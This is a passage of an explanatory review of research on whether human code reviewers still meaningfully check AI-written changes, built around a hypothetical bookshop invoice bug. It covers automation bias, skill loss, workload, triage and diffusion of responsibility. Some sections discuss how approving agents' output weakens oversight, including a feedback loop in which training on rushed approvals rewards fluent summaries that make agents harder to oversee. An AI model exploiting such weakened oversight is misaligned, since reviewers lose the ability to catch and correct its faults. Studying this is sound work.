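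Their results are also better evidence of omission errors than commission errors, because nobody planted false criticisms to see whether the developers would repeat them. The developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points on average, but most of those points may have been reasonable, if minor. Two other developers rated the problems' severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted ones an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional ones 1.6. The planted problems that GPT-4 missed included a converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

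The experiment also didn't properly test Owen's situation, in which a review raises no issues. One of GPT-4's 12 reviews raised none, but an average of two developers per program is too few to learn anything from that case.

A current AI reviewer would catch more faults than GPT-4, but that would not necessarily make the human reading more useful. Researchers still depend on this small experiment. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests how well current AI reviewers find bugs, cites it as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much.

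### How developers now use AI to review

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed another 2,590. Of those surveyed, 82% had themselves used AI to review code, and 93% had seen an AI bot comment on pull requests they reviewed.

They most often used it to understand the change. In one half of the survey, 79% reported doing this, often by asking for a summary or a line-by-line explanation. Interviewees did so more when the change was large or they didn't know that part of the code. The reviewer's own idea of what the change does then comes from an AI, which goes further than deferring to a verdict. If the summary of Ruth's invoice feature left out whose invoices a customer can open, Owen might never think to ask.

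Many also had AI write their comments. 46% chose which of the AI's comments to post, 39% edited them first, and 23% had let the AI post comments automatically without editing. Some comments that appear under a person's name in a project's history may therefore be an AI's work, which makes a substantive review an even weaker sign that a person scrutinized the code.

Few respondents seemed to accept AI comments blindly. When they came across AI comments on a pull request, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI review tool used at work, developers marked 26% of the tool's comments as "Won't Fix" or "Closed" without acting on them.

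Checking an AI's comments doesn't reveal the issues it missed, and developers know this. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. One respondent in the 2024 study said this might happen because reviewers tell themselves that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

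These worries are opinions, and so is the view that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, which 78% held and 4% rejected. In the earlier experiment, developers using GPT-4 reported more problems in total but found no more of the planted ones, so they might reasonably have felt that their reviews were better. Newman and colleagues heard of useful ways to make AI comments more accurate and less wordy, but none that dealt with over-reliance.

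### Passing tests and tidy code

Reviewers have reason to give tests some weight, because a passing test is evidence that the code does what the test checks. People relied on tests long before AI wrote code. Reviewers rely on tests too much if they read less carefully for problems the tests don't cover.

Slight evidence suggests that the AI label encourages this. Khojah and colleagues describe an experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed that a machine had written the change. Gaze data can't show whether the reviewers were checking the quality of the tests, which might be sensible, or using the tests as a substitute for reading the code, which would be less so.

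Reliance on tests also complicates the finding that people look longer at AI-labelled code. Khojah and colleagues left tests out of their files so that participants would have to understand the code by reading it. If participants had seen passing tests, some of their extra attention might have gone to the test results instead. One participant, a software engineer with eight years' experience, described glancing at AI code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise depending on the tests.

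An interviewee told Newman and colleagues about a change that passed the tests and fixed the intended problem, but would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their email. The team realised this only after merging it. In the survey, 27% of respondents reported encountering subtly incorrect code in at least half of their reviews. 40% thought this had become more common since the introduction of AI-assisted programming, while 26% thought it had become rarer. Such cases show that the tests were inadequate, but not that reviewers would have read more carefully without tests.

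Tidy code could have a similar effect. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues, without presenting experimental results, that AI-written code looks plausible even when it is wrong because language models produce whatever is most likely to come next. On this view, human mistakes more often look like mistakes.

Tang and colleagues found some support for the premise, since the AI-written code in their study typically had more comments and better syntax than human code but weaker logic. It is unclear whether this makes people check less. Khojah and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues in which people spent less time looking at code that followed a readability rule, and did not take longer overall when the logic was wrong. They may have looked less because readable code takes less effort to understand.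 Singh and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex, which doesn't fit the idea that neat, simple code makes them less careful.

Researchers could settle much of this by giving reviewers the same faulty change with passing tests, no tests, or tests that fail for an unrelated reason. No published study of AI-written changes appears to have done this. It is plausible that passing tests made Owen careless, but there is more experimental support for the idea that the AI review directed his attention.

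### How much does stated distrust count for?

When asked, reviewers say they are more cautious with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 65% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If they still had doubts, 44% would block approval of an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Respondents also said that for AI-written code they relied less on test coverage as sufficient evidence and more on working through the critical cases themselves.

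Nominal approval of AI-written code would be rare if reviewers behaved as the respondents said they would. But respondents answered matched questions about human and AI changes, which would have made the comparison obvious, and they may have overstated their caution because it is the respectable answer. Even an engineer who sincerely intends to work through every critical case may not do so when six other changes are waiting.

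The eye-tracking study shows that such accounts can be unreliable. Many participants told Khojah and colleagues that they had reviewed the AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements were much the same on the rest of the code. One test manager, who trusted AI code more than human code, reported paying little attention to the labelled segments unless there was time to spare, but the eye tracker recorded more time on them than on the unlabelled code.

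## Do people lose the understanding needed to judge AI-written code?

AI authorship takes Ruth, the directing developer, out of the loop for the invoice change. If she had written the code by hand, she would have known it better than anyone. It doesn't take Owen out of the loop for that change, because an independent reviewer has always judged somebody else's code.

If Ruth had written the feature herself, she would have had to decide how to fetch an invoice. She would probably have looked at how the shop fetches orders and seen that the code checks whose order it is. She might still have forgotten to add the check, but if Owen had asked her what stops one customer from opening another's invoice, she could have answered, or realised that she couldn't. When the agent writes the code, Ruth can answer only if she has studied it since. Otherwise she has to read it or pass the question on to the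 agent.

Either way, the log contains one approval from someone other than the author. If the agent opens the pull request under its own account and both Ruth and Owen approve it, the log contains two, even if nobody can explain the code.

AI authorship affects Owen too, but more slowly. He knows the shop's code because he has written parts of it, and his knowledge will go out of date if agents write those parts from now on. Researchers have run good experiments on people in Ruth's position, but hardly any on people in Owen's.

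### Learning a new library with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when an AI helps them. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in a fellowship programme there. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once.

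The researchers randomly gave half of the programmers an AI assistant in a chat window. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see their code, and could write a complete, correct solution on request. Both groups could search the web and had 35 minutes to write a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones.

Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested debugging, reading code and understanding Trio's concepts, but not writing code, because programmers can easily correct syntax errors with an AI or a web search. The quiz is therefore a reasonable test of the knowledge a reviewer needs. In two pilot studies, a quarter or more of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so the researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

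The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation and was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which was not statistically significant, though four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

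The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they have a plausible explanation for the result. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so people had to learn how it works to fix them. The pattern also resembles the navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris, in which passive users kept track of the facts but were worse at saying what those facts meant.

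The results varied widely with how people used the AI:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
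| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%, so half of the AI users account for nearly all of the gap.

People chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable to begin with, so their scores don't show that asking questions protects understanding. Anthropic doesn't claim that how people used the AI caused the difference in scores, and groups of two to seven people are too small for much confidence. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, which suggests that effort only helps if it involves thinking about the code.

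The experiment measured what people learned about one library, Trio, in about an hour. It did not measure whether they lost skills they already had. Someone who has learned less about Trio is presumably worse at reviewing code that uses it, but Shen and Tamkin did not test that, since nobody reviewed a pull request. They also asked participants to work as fast as possible, and no participant had a job that depended on remembering Trio.

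### Understanding what one's own agent wrote

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to reduce learning more than a chat window does, because agents leave people less to do. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in *(Im)Paired Programming*, and asked people about the code they had just submitted rather than about a library.

In the study, 54 computer science students each built a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited their code directly. The other had a chatbot that could only offer generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered up to 12 questions about their own code and could see only the snippets included in the questions.

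The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They did worse on three of the four types of question, including recognising which functions their code contained and saying what a piece of it was for. The exception was predicting how the website would behave if a given piece of code changed, which is probably the closest of the four to what a reviewer does. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Ruth would struggle to answer Owen's questions than that she would misjudge a line of code in front of her.

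The students then had to add features to their own websites with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did about as well as the others. They had started with better code but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse.

Among students who used a chatbot, those who knew more about web programming built better websites. Nearly all the students who used an agent built good websites, but the more knowledgeable ones still understood theirs better. Good code is therefore now weaker evidence that the person submitting it understands it.

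The agent users rated their own understanding lower than the chatbot users did, but still preferred the agent. One user rarely reviewed the agent's changes, despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". The participants were students earning course credit for code they would never need again. A developer who will have to maintain the code has more reason to study it.

### Reading code that someone else produced

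In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave beginners a task closer to Owen's. Thirty-two students from introductory programming courses read descriptions of small functions, then read code for those functions written by an AI model, Code Llama. Some of the code was wrong. One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and sort the results, but it then reversed the words back. For each function, the students had to predict the code's output for three inputs.

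They succeeded on 32.5% of the 160 tasks. They struggled partly because they didn't know some of the Python syntax and were too confident that the code was correct. The study shows that people need to know a fair amount of programming before they can check even a few lines of code, which will matter if future reviewers learn mainly by directing agents. It had no human-written code for comparison, so it can't show that AI-written code is harder to understand.

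Most of the evidence on experienced developers is self-reported. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for software teams. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Asked how well they understood AI-written code, 58% said they grasped the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

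In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. If both sets of answers are accurate, much of this review ends with someone approving code they only partly understand. Just 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if companies believe that human reviewers can't cope. The 26% also leaves out anyone who was only fairly confident. Older Microsoft research on code review suggests that reviewers did not grasp every detail of human-written changes either, so the 58% is hard to interpret without a matching figure for human-written code.

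*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) is a survey comparing programming with and without AI. Respondents said that with AI they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do, spent less time stepping through it to find problems, and felt less in control of its design. But they reported practically no change in finding and fixing bugs. They may be right that the bugs still get fixed, perhaps because the AI now does more of the fixing.

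In a survey by the software company Atlassian, only 15% of engineers were very confident that they could reconstruct the reasoning behind an AI-assisted decision six months later. There is no comparable figure for decisions made without AI, and programmers forget the reasons for those too. But a programmer who made a decision must once have had a reason for it, whereas Ruth may never have known why the agent fetched invoices by number alone.

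### What staff at AI companies say about reading code

Bodkin and colleagues quote three people who build AI models and describe losing touch with the code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first wrote. Roon said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

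There is little reason to doubt these first-hand accounts of how the speakers themselves work, but they are much weaker evidence about everyone else at their companies. Bodkin and colleagues chose the quotations to support a proposal for auditing what staff understand, and a researcher who says that nobody needs to read the code any more is also praising their employer's product.

Selsam's phrase about ability and will covers two problems. Someone who has lost only the will to read code could still judge it if a manager insisted. The Anthropic employee's remark is the clearest sign of lost understanding, because that person tried to work out what had gone wrong and couldn't. All three seem to be describing work they directed themselves, which puts them in Ruth's position. None mentions approving a colleague's change.

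### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from Bainbridge's observation that automation removes the practice people need to step in. Someone who uses an agent less often looks for evidence, considers alternatives or works through a problem, and so gets worse at these things. The agent also produces more material than anyone can follow, and asks for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve.

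They also describe a feedback loop. Companies use people's approvals to judge and train their agents. If tired users approve whatever has a fluent summary, training will reward fluent summaries, which make the next approval easier still. Nominal approvals could therefore make later agents harder to oversee.

The argument is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present no new data, and much of the research they cite is about other kinds of work. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but that doesn't show that developers who use AI will overlook a missing access check. The most relevant evidence is a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced developers overseeing coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite it as finding that developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review", treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to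 what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These findings describe how the developers worked at the time. Showing that overseeing agents had made them worse at judging code would require testing the same people before and after months of doing it.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" as the least understanding an overseer needs to find errors in a plausible output, rebuild the reasoning behind it without help, and recognise when to stop and call in someone else. Strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for weakness in another.

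They distinguish this from automation bias, since a sceptical reviewer may still understand too little to judge a change. They also distinguish it from the loss of manual skill. A developer doesn't need to remember syntax, but does need to know how the system can fail and which rules must always hold. In the bookshop, one such rule is that customers can see only their own invoices. Owen could be badly out of practice at writing code and still catch the fault if he remembered that rule and could recognise code that breaks it.

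This account is useful for describing what a reviewer has to know, but Lin and colleagues give weaker support for their claim that oversight often collapses suddenly at the threshold instead of declining gradually. They reason that a working AI hides its user's ignorance until something unusual happens. That explains why people might discover the problem suddenly, but not why they would lose the ability to oversee the AI all at once. A reviewer who understands half of a system may simply catch fewer faults than one who understands all of it. Their graph of the collapse illustrates the idea and does not plot measurements.

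### Can AI explanations restore understanding?

An agent can explain its code whenever anyone asks. If Ruth can't tell Owen who can open an invoice, he can ask the agent, which can reread all nine files in seconds and may well expose the fault by answering that any logged-in customer can. In some respects the agent is a better source than a human author who wrote the code a month ago and has half forgotten it.

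But Owen has to think of the question, and a general summary may not prompt him to ask it. Someone who already knows that invoices must stay private will get more from the same agent than someone who doesn't.

Studies conflict on whether asking the AI to explain its code helps people understand it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two people who had the AI write code and then questioned it about the code scored highest. Among the agent users that Balepur and colleagues studied, the six who asked the agent to explain the code averaged about 64% on the comprehension questions. The 25 who pasted in the task requirements averaged 65%, and the nine who told the agent in technical terms what to write averaged 74%. (The paper's text says that those who pasted the requirements scored lowest, but its table puts those who asked for explanations slightly lower.) These averages don't show that explanations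 are useless, because many students used more than one approach and students may ask for an explanation because they are already lost.

How the students reviewed the agent's edits seemed to matter more. Those who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78%, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next prompt. The students who went file by file also knew more about web programming beforehand, and even they scored below the average for the chatbot group, who had written most of their own code.

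Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations would help, but argue that they aren't enough. Explanations can be wrong, can make people trust an output too much, and still require the reader to think. Lin and colleagues add that following someone's reasoning is easier than rebuilding it, so a person who has read a good explanation may overestimate how much they know.

Other research suggests that people can manage with less understanding than these arguments assume. In *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of people changing unfamiliar code, participants with AI succeeded more often than those without it, and the AI sometimes made up for a person's flawed understanding. One participant who handed most of the coding to the AI still failed. However, the study counted a change as successful if it worked, and the invoice feature would have met that standard.

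Developers also report learning from AI. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 37% described taking on work that had previously been beyond them. Some said they had learned new skills. Choudhuri asked what AI had enabled them to do, so the survey was bound to collect more gains than losses. But someone who uses AI to work on an unfamiliar part of the code may end up knowing more about it than if they had never worked on it. The experiments could not detect that benefit because they gave everyone the same task.

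### How strong is the evidence for each kind of loss?

The evidence is different for noticing problems, for understanding them and for long-term skill.

There is little evidence that working with agents has made reviewers worse at noticing problems. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more likely to end in approval in both groups, so the agents in a project don't seem to have caused the change. However, developers in the comparison projects may have used AI that left no visible trace, and the records don't include faults that reviewers missed.

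Nobody has yet shown that experienced programmers lose their skill through years of directing agents, and agents that write whole changes haven't been common for long enough to find out. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, using contests that ban AI to test what they could do alone. The results are consistent with these contests admitting people who use AI alongside practice and excluding those who use it instead of practice. The study concerns people building a skill rather than experts losing one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage data covers far more people but doesn't record what they learn.

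The evidence is strongest for lost understanding, mainly in the developer who directs the AI. In two experiments, people who had AI do the work knew less afterwards about the library or the code, and developers report the same. The loss can also affect a whole team. Willison (2026), a programmer who has had a similar experience with his own AI-assisted projects, quotes the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey on a student team she coached. By the seventh or eighth week, the team couldn't make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system fitted together.

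For the independent reviewer, the link is still an inference, because none of these studies compared reviewers on the same faulty change with and without an informed author to question. Owen has lost a colleague who could answer his questions, so it is reasonable to expect him to miss more faults. But he may rarely have asked Ruth anything, and an agent may now answer him just as well.

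## What else could explain approval without scrutiny?

Suppose Owen is wary of AI and knows the bookshop's code thoroughly. He could still approve the invoice change after a quick scroll, because 19 other changes are waiting and he has an hour for all of them.

### An hour to review twenty changes

Suppose 5% of the changes have a serious fault, and Owen catches 60% of these faults if he spends 30 minutes reading each change carefully, but only 15% if he skims each one in three minutes.

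If he skims all 20 changes, he catches an average of 20 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.15 faults. If he reads two carefully and approves the rest unread, he catches an average of 2 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.06. Skimming catches more because a careful reading takes ten times as long but catches only four times as many faults.

Now suppose the reviewer can tell that one of the changes has a 25% chance of a serious fault. If he reads that one carefully and skims ten others, he catches 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.225 faults on average, compared with 0.18 if he skims all 20. With these numbers, reading a change carefully is worth the time when it is more than three times as likely to be faulty as the others.

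So skimming can be the best use of the hour even though each approval is weak evidence that the change is sound. A change has a 5% chance of a serious fault before Owen skims it and a 4.3% chance after he approves it. A careful reading would have lowered that to 2.1%. He misses the fault in 85% of the faulty changes he skims and approves them as he would sound ones, which can happen even if he doesn't trust a machine too much. Moray and Inagaki's objection about complacency applies here too, since a missed fault doesn't show that someone checked less than they should have.

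Even if Owen is using his hour as well as anyone could, the bookshop may be giving him far too little time. Replacing a skim with a careful reading takes 27 more minutes and catches 0.0225 more faults on average, or one more fault for every 20 extra hours. The extra reading is therefore worthwhile if a serious fault would harm the shop more than losing 20 hours of work, as a leak of customers' addresses surely would.

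The example also assumes that changes he doesn't reach go in anyway. If they had to wait, two careful readings would let through an average of 0.04 faults in the hour, and 20 skims would let through 0.85. Careful reading would then give the shop fewer faults, but only a tenth as many changes as skimming.

### Six rival explanations

Hiding the green ticks and the AI review should make Owen read more closely if automation bias is the problem, but should not help him much if the problem is unfamiliarity.

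| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart | Do existing data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too many changes per reviewer | Scrutiny falls as the queue grows, even for handwritten changes with no AI review, and recovers when the queue shrinks | Partly |
| Output targets | Scrutiny falls when a target begins, and differs between teams that have the same tools and workload but different targets | Barely |
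| Sensible triage by risk | Light approvals go to changes where a fault is unlikely or cheap, while risky changes get as much attention as before | Partly |
| Diffusion of responsibility | People read less when anyone else is also responsible, whether a colleague or a tool, and more when they alone are responsible | Partly, but only among human reviewers |
| Intent that cannot be reconstructed | A note on what the change is meant to do helps even reviewers who know the code well and see no automated verdict | No |
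| Scrutiny that leaves no trace | Comments become rarer, but reading time and the detection rate stay the same | No |

### Too many changes per reviewer

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted programming arrived, while 22% said it had become easier. 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least half the time. Using AI to review didn't seem to solve the problem. Developers who did so reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because the busiest reviewers had the most reason to try it.

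Overload could explain why, in the records of He and colleagues, the median reviewer's silent approvals doubled while their commented reviews stayed flat. It could also explain why Bodkin and colleagues found that comments per line fell for both AI-written changes and those with no detected AI use. Neither result rules out automation bias, since handwritten changes can also have green ticks that reviewers trust too much. Parasuraman and Manzey also included workload in their account of automation bias, so a heavy review queue is partly an alternative explanation and partly a cause of the bias itself.

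In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 open-source reviewers who had each reviewed at least ten changes by AI agents during 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the share that were approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% overall, and comments on the code became rarer. But in the same projects, the approval rate for human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Overload alone doesn't explain this pattern well, because reviewers who were merely short of time would presumably have approved more human-written changes too.

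Yu and colleagues consider whether reviewers correctly learned to trust the agents more, felt pressure to approve from a growing backlog, or stopped looking closely out of habit. They favour habit under a growing workload, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that a reviewer who had sensibly come to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected as closely as before.

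This argument is weak because a reviewer has less to say about a good change, however closely they read it. Someone who correctly expects fewer faults also has good reason to read less. All the agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. The median wait for a reviewer's response also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests longer queues but doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

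*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes an experiment at Meta that comes closest to a randomised test of the overload explanation. For half of 28,000 authors, the company changed the list of suggested reviewers so that less busy colleagues appeared nearer the top. The recent workload of the first person on the list fell by about 18%, but the time reviewers spent viewing each change didn't change detectably. This is slight evidence against overload, but the experiment moved work between people without reducing the total, and it took place before coding agents were common.

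### Pressure to merge

A company can add to the pressure by counting merged changes. Reading carefully then gains Owen nothing and delays Ruth, who has her own targets to meet. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 42% of developers felt pressure to speed up reviews more often than before AI-assisted programming, and 13% felt it less often. One interviewee said that code authors "want an approval, they don't want a review", and another mentioned having to merge three pull requests a week.

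The company that He and colleagues studied had this kind of target, but output barely changed when the chief technology officer announced it. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers hadn't met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The announcement alone doesn't seem to have caused the surge in code changes, though it did prompt many developers to start using AI. It may also have made reviewers more lenient. The study couldn't isolate that effect because everyone at the company received the same target on the same day. A better test would compare teams with the same tools and similar queues, some judged on the changes they merge and others on the faults they catch.

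### Deciding what deserves a careful reading

Reviewers often skim on purpose. Newman and colleagues found that 57% of respondents chose which parts of a change to look at, and 36% assessed a change's risk to decide how much attention it needed.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports how willing practitioners were to accept various code changes without further explanation if the tests passed. The respondents were apparently the same 239 who told Rahman and colleagues that they were wary of AI-written changes. For AI-written changes, 73.6% were likely to accept a low-risk cleanup, but only 5.4% were likely to accept code affecting security. The figures for human-written changes were 86.2% and 8.4%, so the type of change mattered far more than its author. The gap between authors was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where 52.3% were likely to accept a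 human's work and 19.7% an AI's.

These answers are consistent with reviewers triaging sensibly. If passing tests had been enough to reassure them, they would probably have been much more willing to accept the security changes.

Triage works only if reviewers can tell which changes are risky. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes the statistical model Meta uses for this, which predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident. The paper's example of the goal is to flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then be 13.5 times as likely as the rest to cause an incident, well above the threefold difference that justified a careful reading in Owen's hour. But a leak that nobody notices isn't recorded as an incident, so a model like this could rate the invoice change as safe.

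AI has also made an author's track record less useful to reviewers. An interviewee told Newman and colleagues that reviewers used to go easier on code from people whose work was usually sound. Now, the interviewee said, reviewers need to scrutinize every change "as if an intern has written the code", because even a good author may have barely looked at it.

Triage is a poor defence of Owen's approval, though it is a good defence of skimming in general, because the invoice feature gives access to customers' records and that is a reason to read the code carefully. If he skimmed it because it looked routine, he misjudged the risk, and the green ticks may have contributed to that mistake.

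### Someone else will have checked it

People are less likely to act when they share responsibility with others, which psychologists call the bystander effect. Meta tested for it in code review in 2023. Code authors could ask a whole team for a review without naming anyone. For half of the 12,500 authors in the test, the system also picked one suitable person at random from its top three suggestions. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* reports that this cut the time that changes spent in review by 11.6% but did not significantly affect how long reviewers looked at each change.

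In an experiment at Meta, sharing responsibility delayed reviews, but there was no sign that it made them shallower. The experiment didn't involve AI reviewers, which give everyone another party to rely on. Ruth may count on Owen to find any problems, Owen may assume that Ruth tested the feature, and both may expect the AI reviewer to have caught anything serious. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), a survey study, suggests that when AI both writes code and points out its defects, it may become less clear who has the authority to judge the code.

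*Engagement in Code Review* (2025) found something closer to the opposite. Engineers described responsibility for quality as shared with the team when colleagues reviewed their code, but as personal when they dealt with feedback from a language model. But these engineers, like Ruth, were deciding what to do about criticism. Owen might feel less responsible when an AI reviewer has found nothing to criticise.

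In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 Microsoft developers about how much of their work they would hand over to AI. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on their behalf, while those who found a task more demanding were more willing to let AI make the decisions and to make their own approval optional. Overload and a weak sense of responsibility could therefore both lead developers to approve code with little scrutiny. But the survey covered many kinds of work and asked about preferences, so it doesn't show how these developers review code.

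An experiment could distinguish diffusion of responsibility from automation bias by telling some reviewers that an AI had found no problems, telling others that a named colleague had found none, and telling a third group nothing. If the first two groups read less than the third by the same amount, special deference to machines can't be the reason. Nobody appears to have run this comparison on AI-written changes.

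### Code whose purpose nobody can explain

Owen could know every file in the bookshop's code and still not know what this change was supposed to do. Ruth may have wanted support staff to be able to open any customer's invoice, or she may never have considered the question, leaving the agent to settle it by default. In the second case, Owen has no decision to check the code against. This differs from unfamiliarity, which is a gap in the reviewer's own knowledge, because the missing reason may never have existed.

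In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of developers said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change than before AI-assisted programming, and 26% said less often. But 47% said that descriptions lacked necessary context less often, and 20% said more often. Perhaps agents write fuller descriptions than people used to, while the people submitting the changes understand them less. The survey found no clear change in how often missing reasons kept developers from reviewing effectively.

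Some teams have tried giving reviewers more information about what the author intended. 26% of respondents chose this as one of the two most helpful ways of dealing with review problems, the second-highest share. This shows that reviewers find it helpful, but doesn't show whether they catch more faults with it.

Missing intent doesn't explain quick approvals well by itself, because a puzzled reviewer would normally ask a question or put the change aside. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 64.9% of respondents said that a vague or generic AI-written description made them more likely to postpone or skip a review. A reviewer who can postpone probably will, but one with a deadline may approve the change and hope it works.

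### Careful reading without comments

Reviewers may also be reading as carefully as before but writing fewer comments. Newman and colleagues found that 38% of those asked were selective about commenting and avoided raising lesser issues. Reviewers also used to write comments to teach the author, and they have less reason to do so when an agent wrote the code. In the same survey, 62% said reviewing felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. A respondent in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* now leaves "one clear checklist comment rather than many inline comments" on low-effort AI submissions.

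A reviewer who made this switch would seem from the records to be paying less attention, even if they checked the code just as thoroughly. Bodkin and colleagues could therefore have found fewer comments partly because reviewers were teaching less.

Companies can log viewing time as well as comments. Meta records how long reviewers have each change open, and it monitored this during its experiments in case reviewers started rubber-stamping. The measure is imperfect because someone can leave a change open without reading it. Still, if comments had halved and viewing time had not, that would be good evidence that reviewers were scrutinizing changes without commenting on them. No such comparison for AI-written changes seems to be public.

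This explanation probably accounts for only part of the change. Newman and colleagues also asked developers whether they had reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 47% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted programming, while 19% said it happened less often. Developers who still read code as closely as before would have no reason to report an increase.

### How practitioners explain the change

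Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads about code review to find out what people in the industry think is happening. They used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100, then used those labels to build a causal diagram, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

Practitioners usually cite the volume of code first. Agents write code faster than people can read it, so reviewers skim, and the constant load makes them less willing to review carefully. Reviewers are also less careful when the code looks polished, though those who are sceptical of AI read more closely. When nobody knows why the code was written the way it was, reviewing takes longer and is less effective even with full effort. Shallow reviews leave the team with a poorer understanding of its own code, which makes later reviews harder.

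Newman and colleagues found that 71% of developers now focus more on higher-level concerns, such as design and intent. Many reviewers welcome this shift, but the diagram also includes a risk that some practitioners warn about, which is that developers stop learning how the code works line by line. In the invoice change, the design was fine and the fault was in one line.

The diagram includes most of the rival explanations, along with versions of automation bias and unfamiliarity. Researchers can use it to design studies but not to determine which cause matters most, because a link means only that practitioners have claimed a connection and the researchers found the claim worth including. Agarwal and colleagues call the theory "proposed" and warn that their sources over-represent enthusiastic early adopters and companies with something to sell. Language models may have written some of the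 posts.

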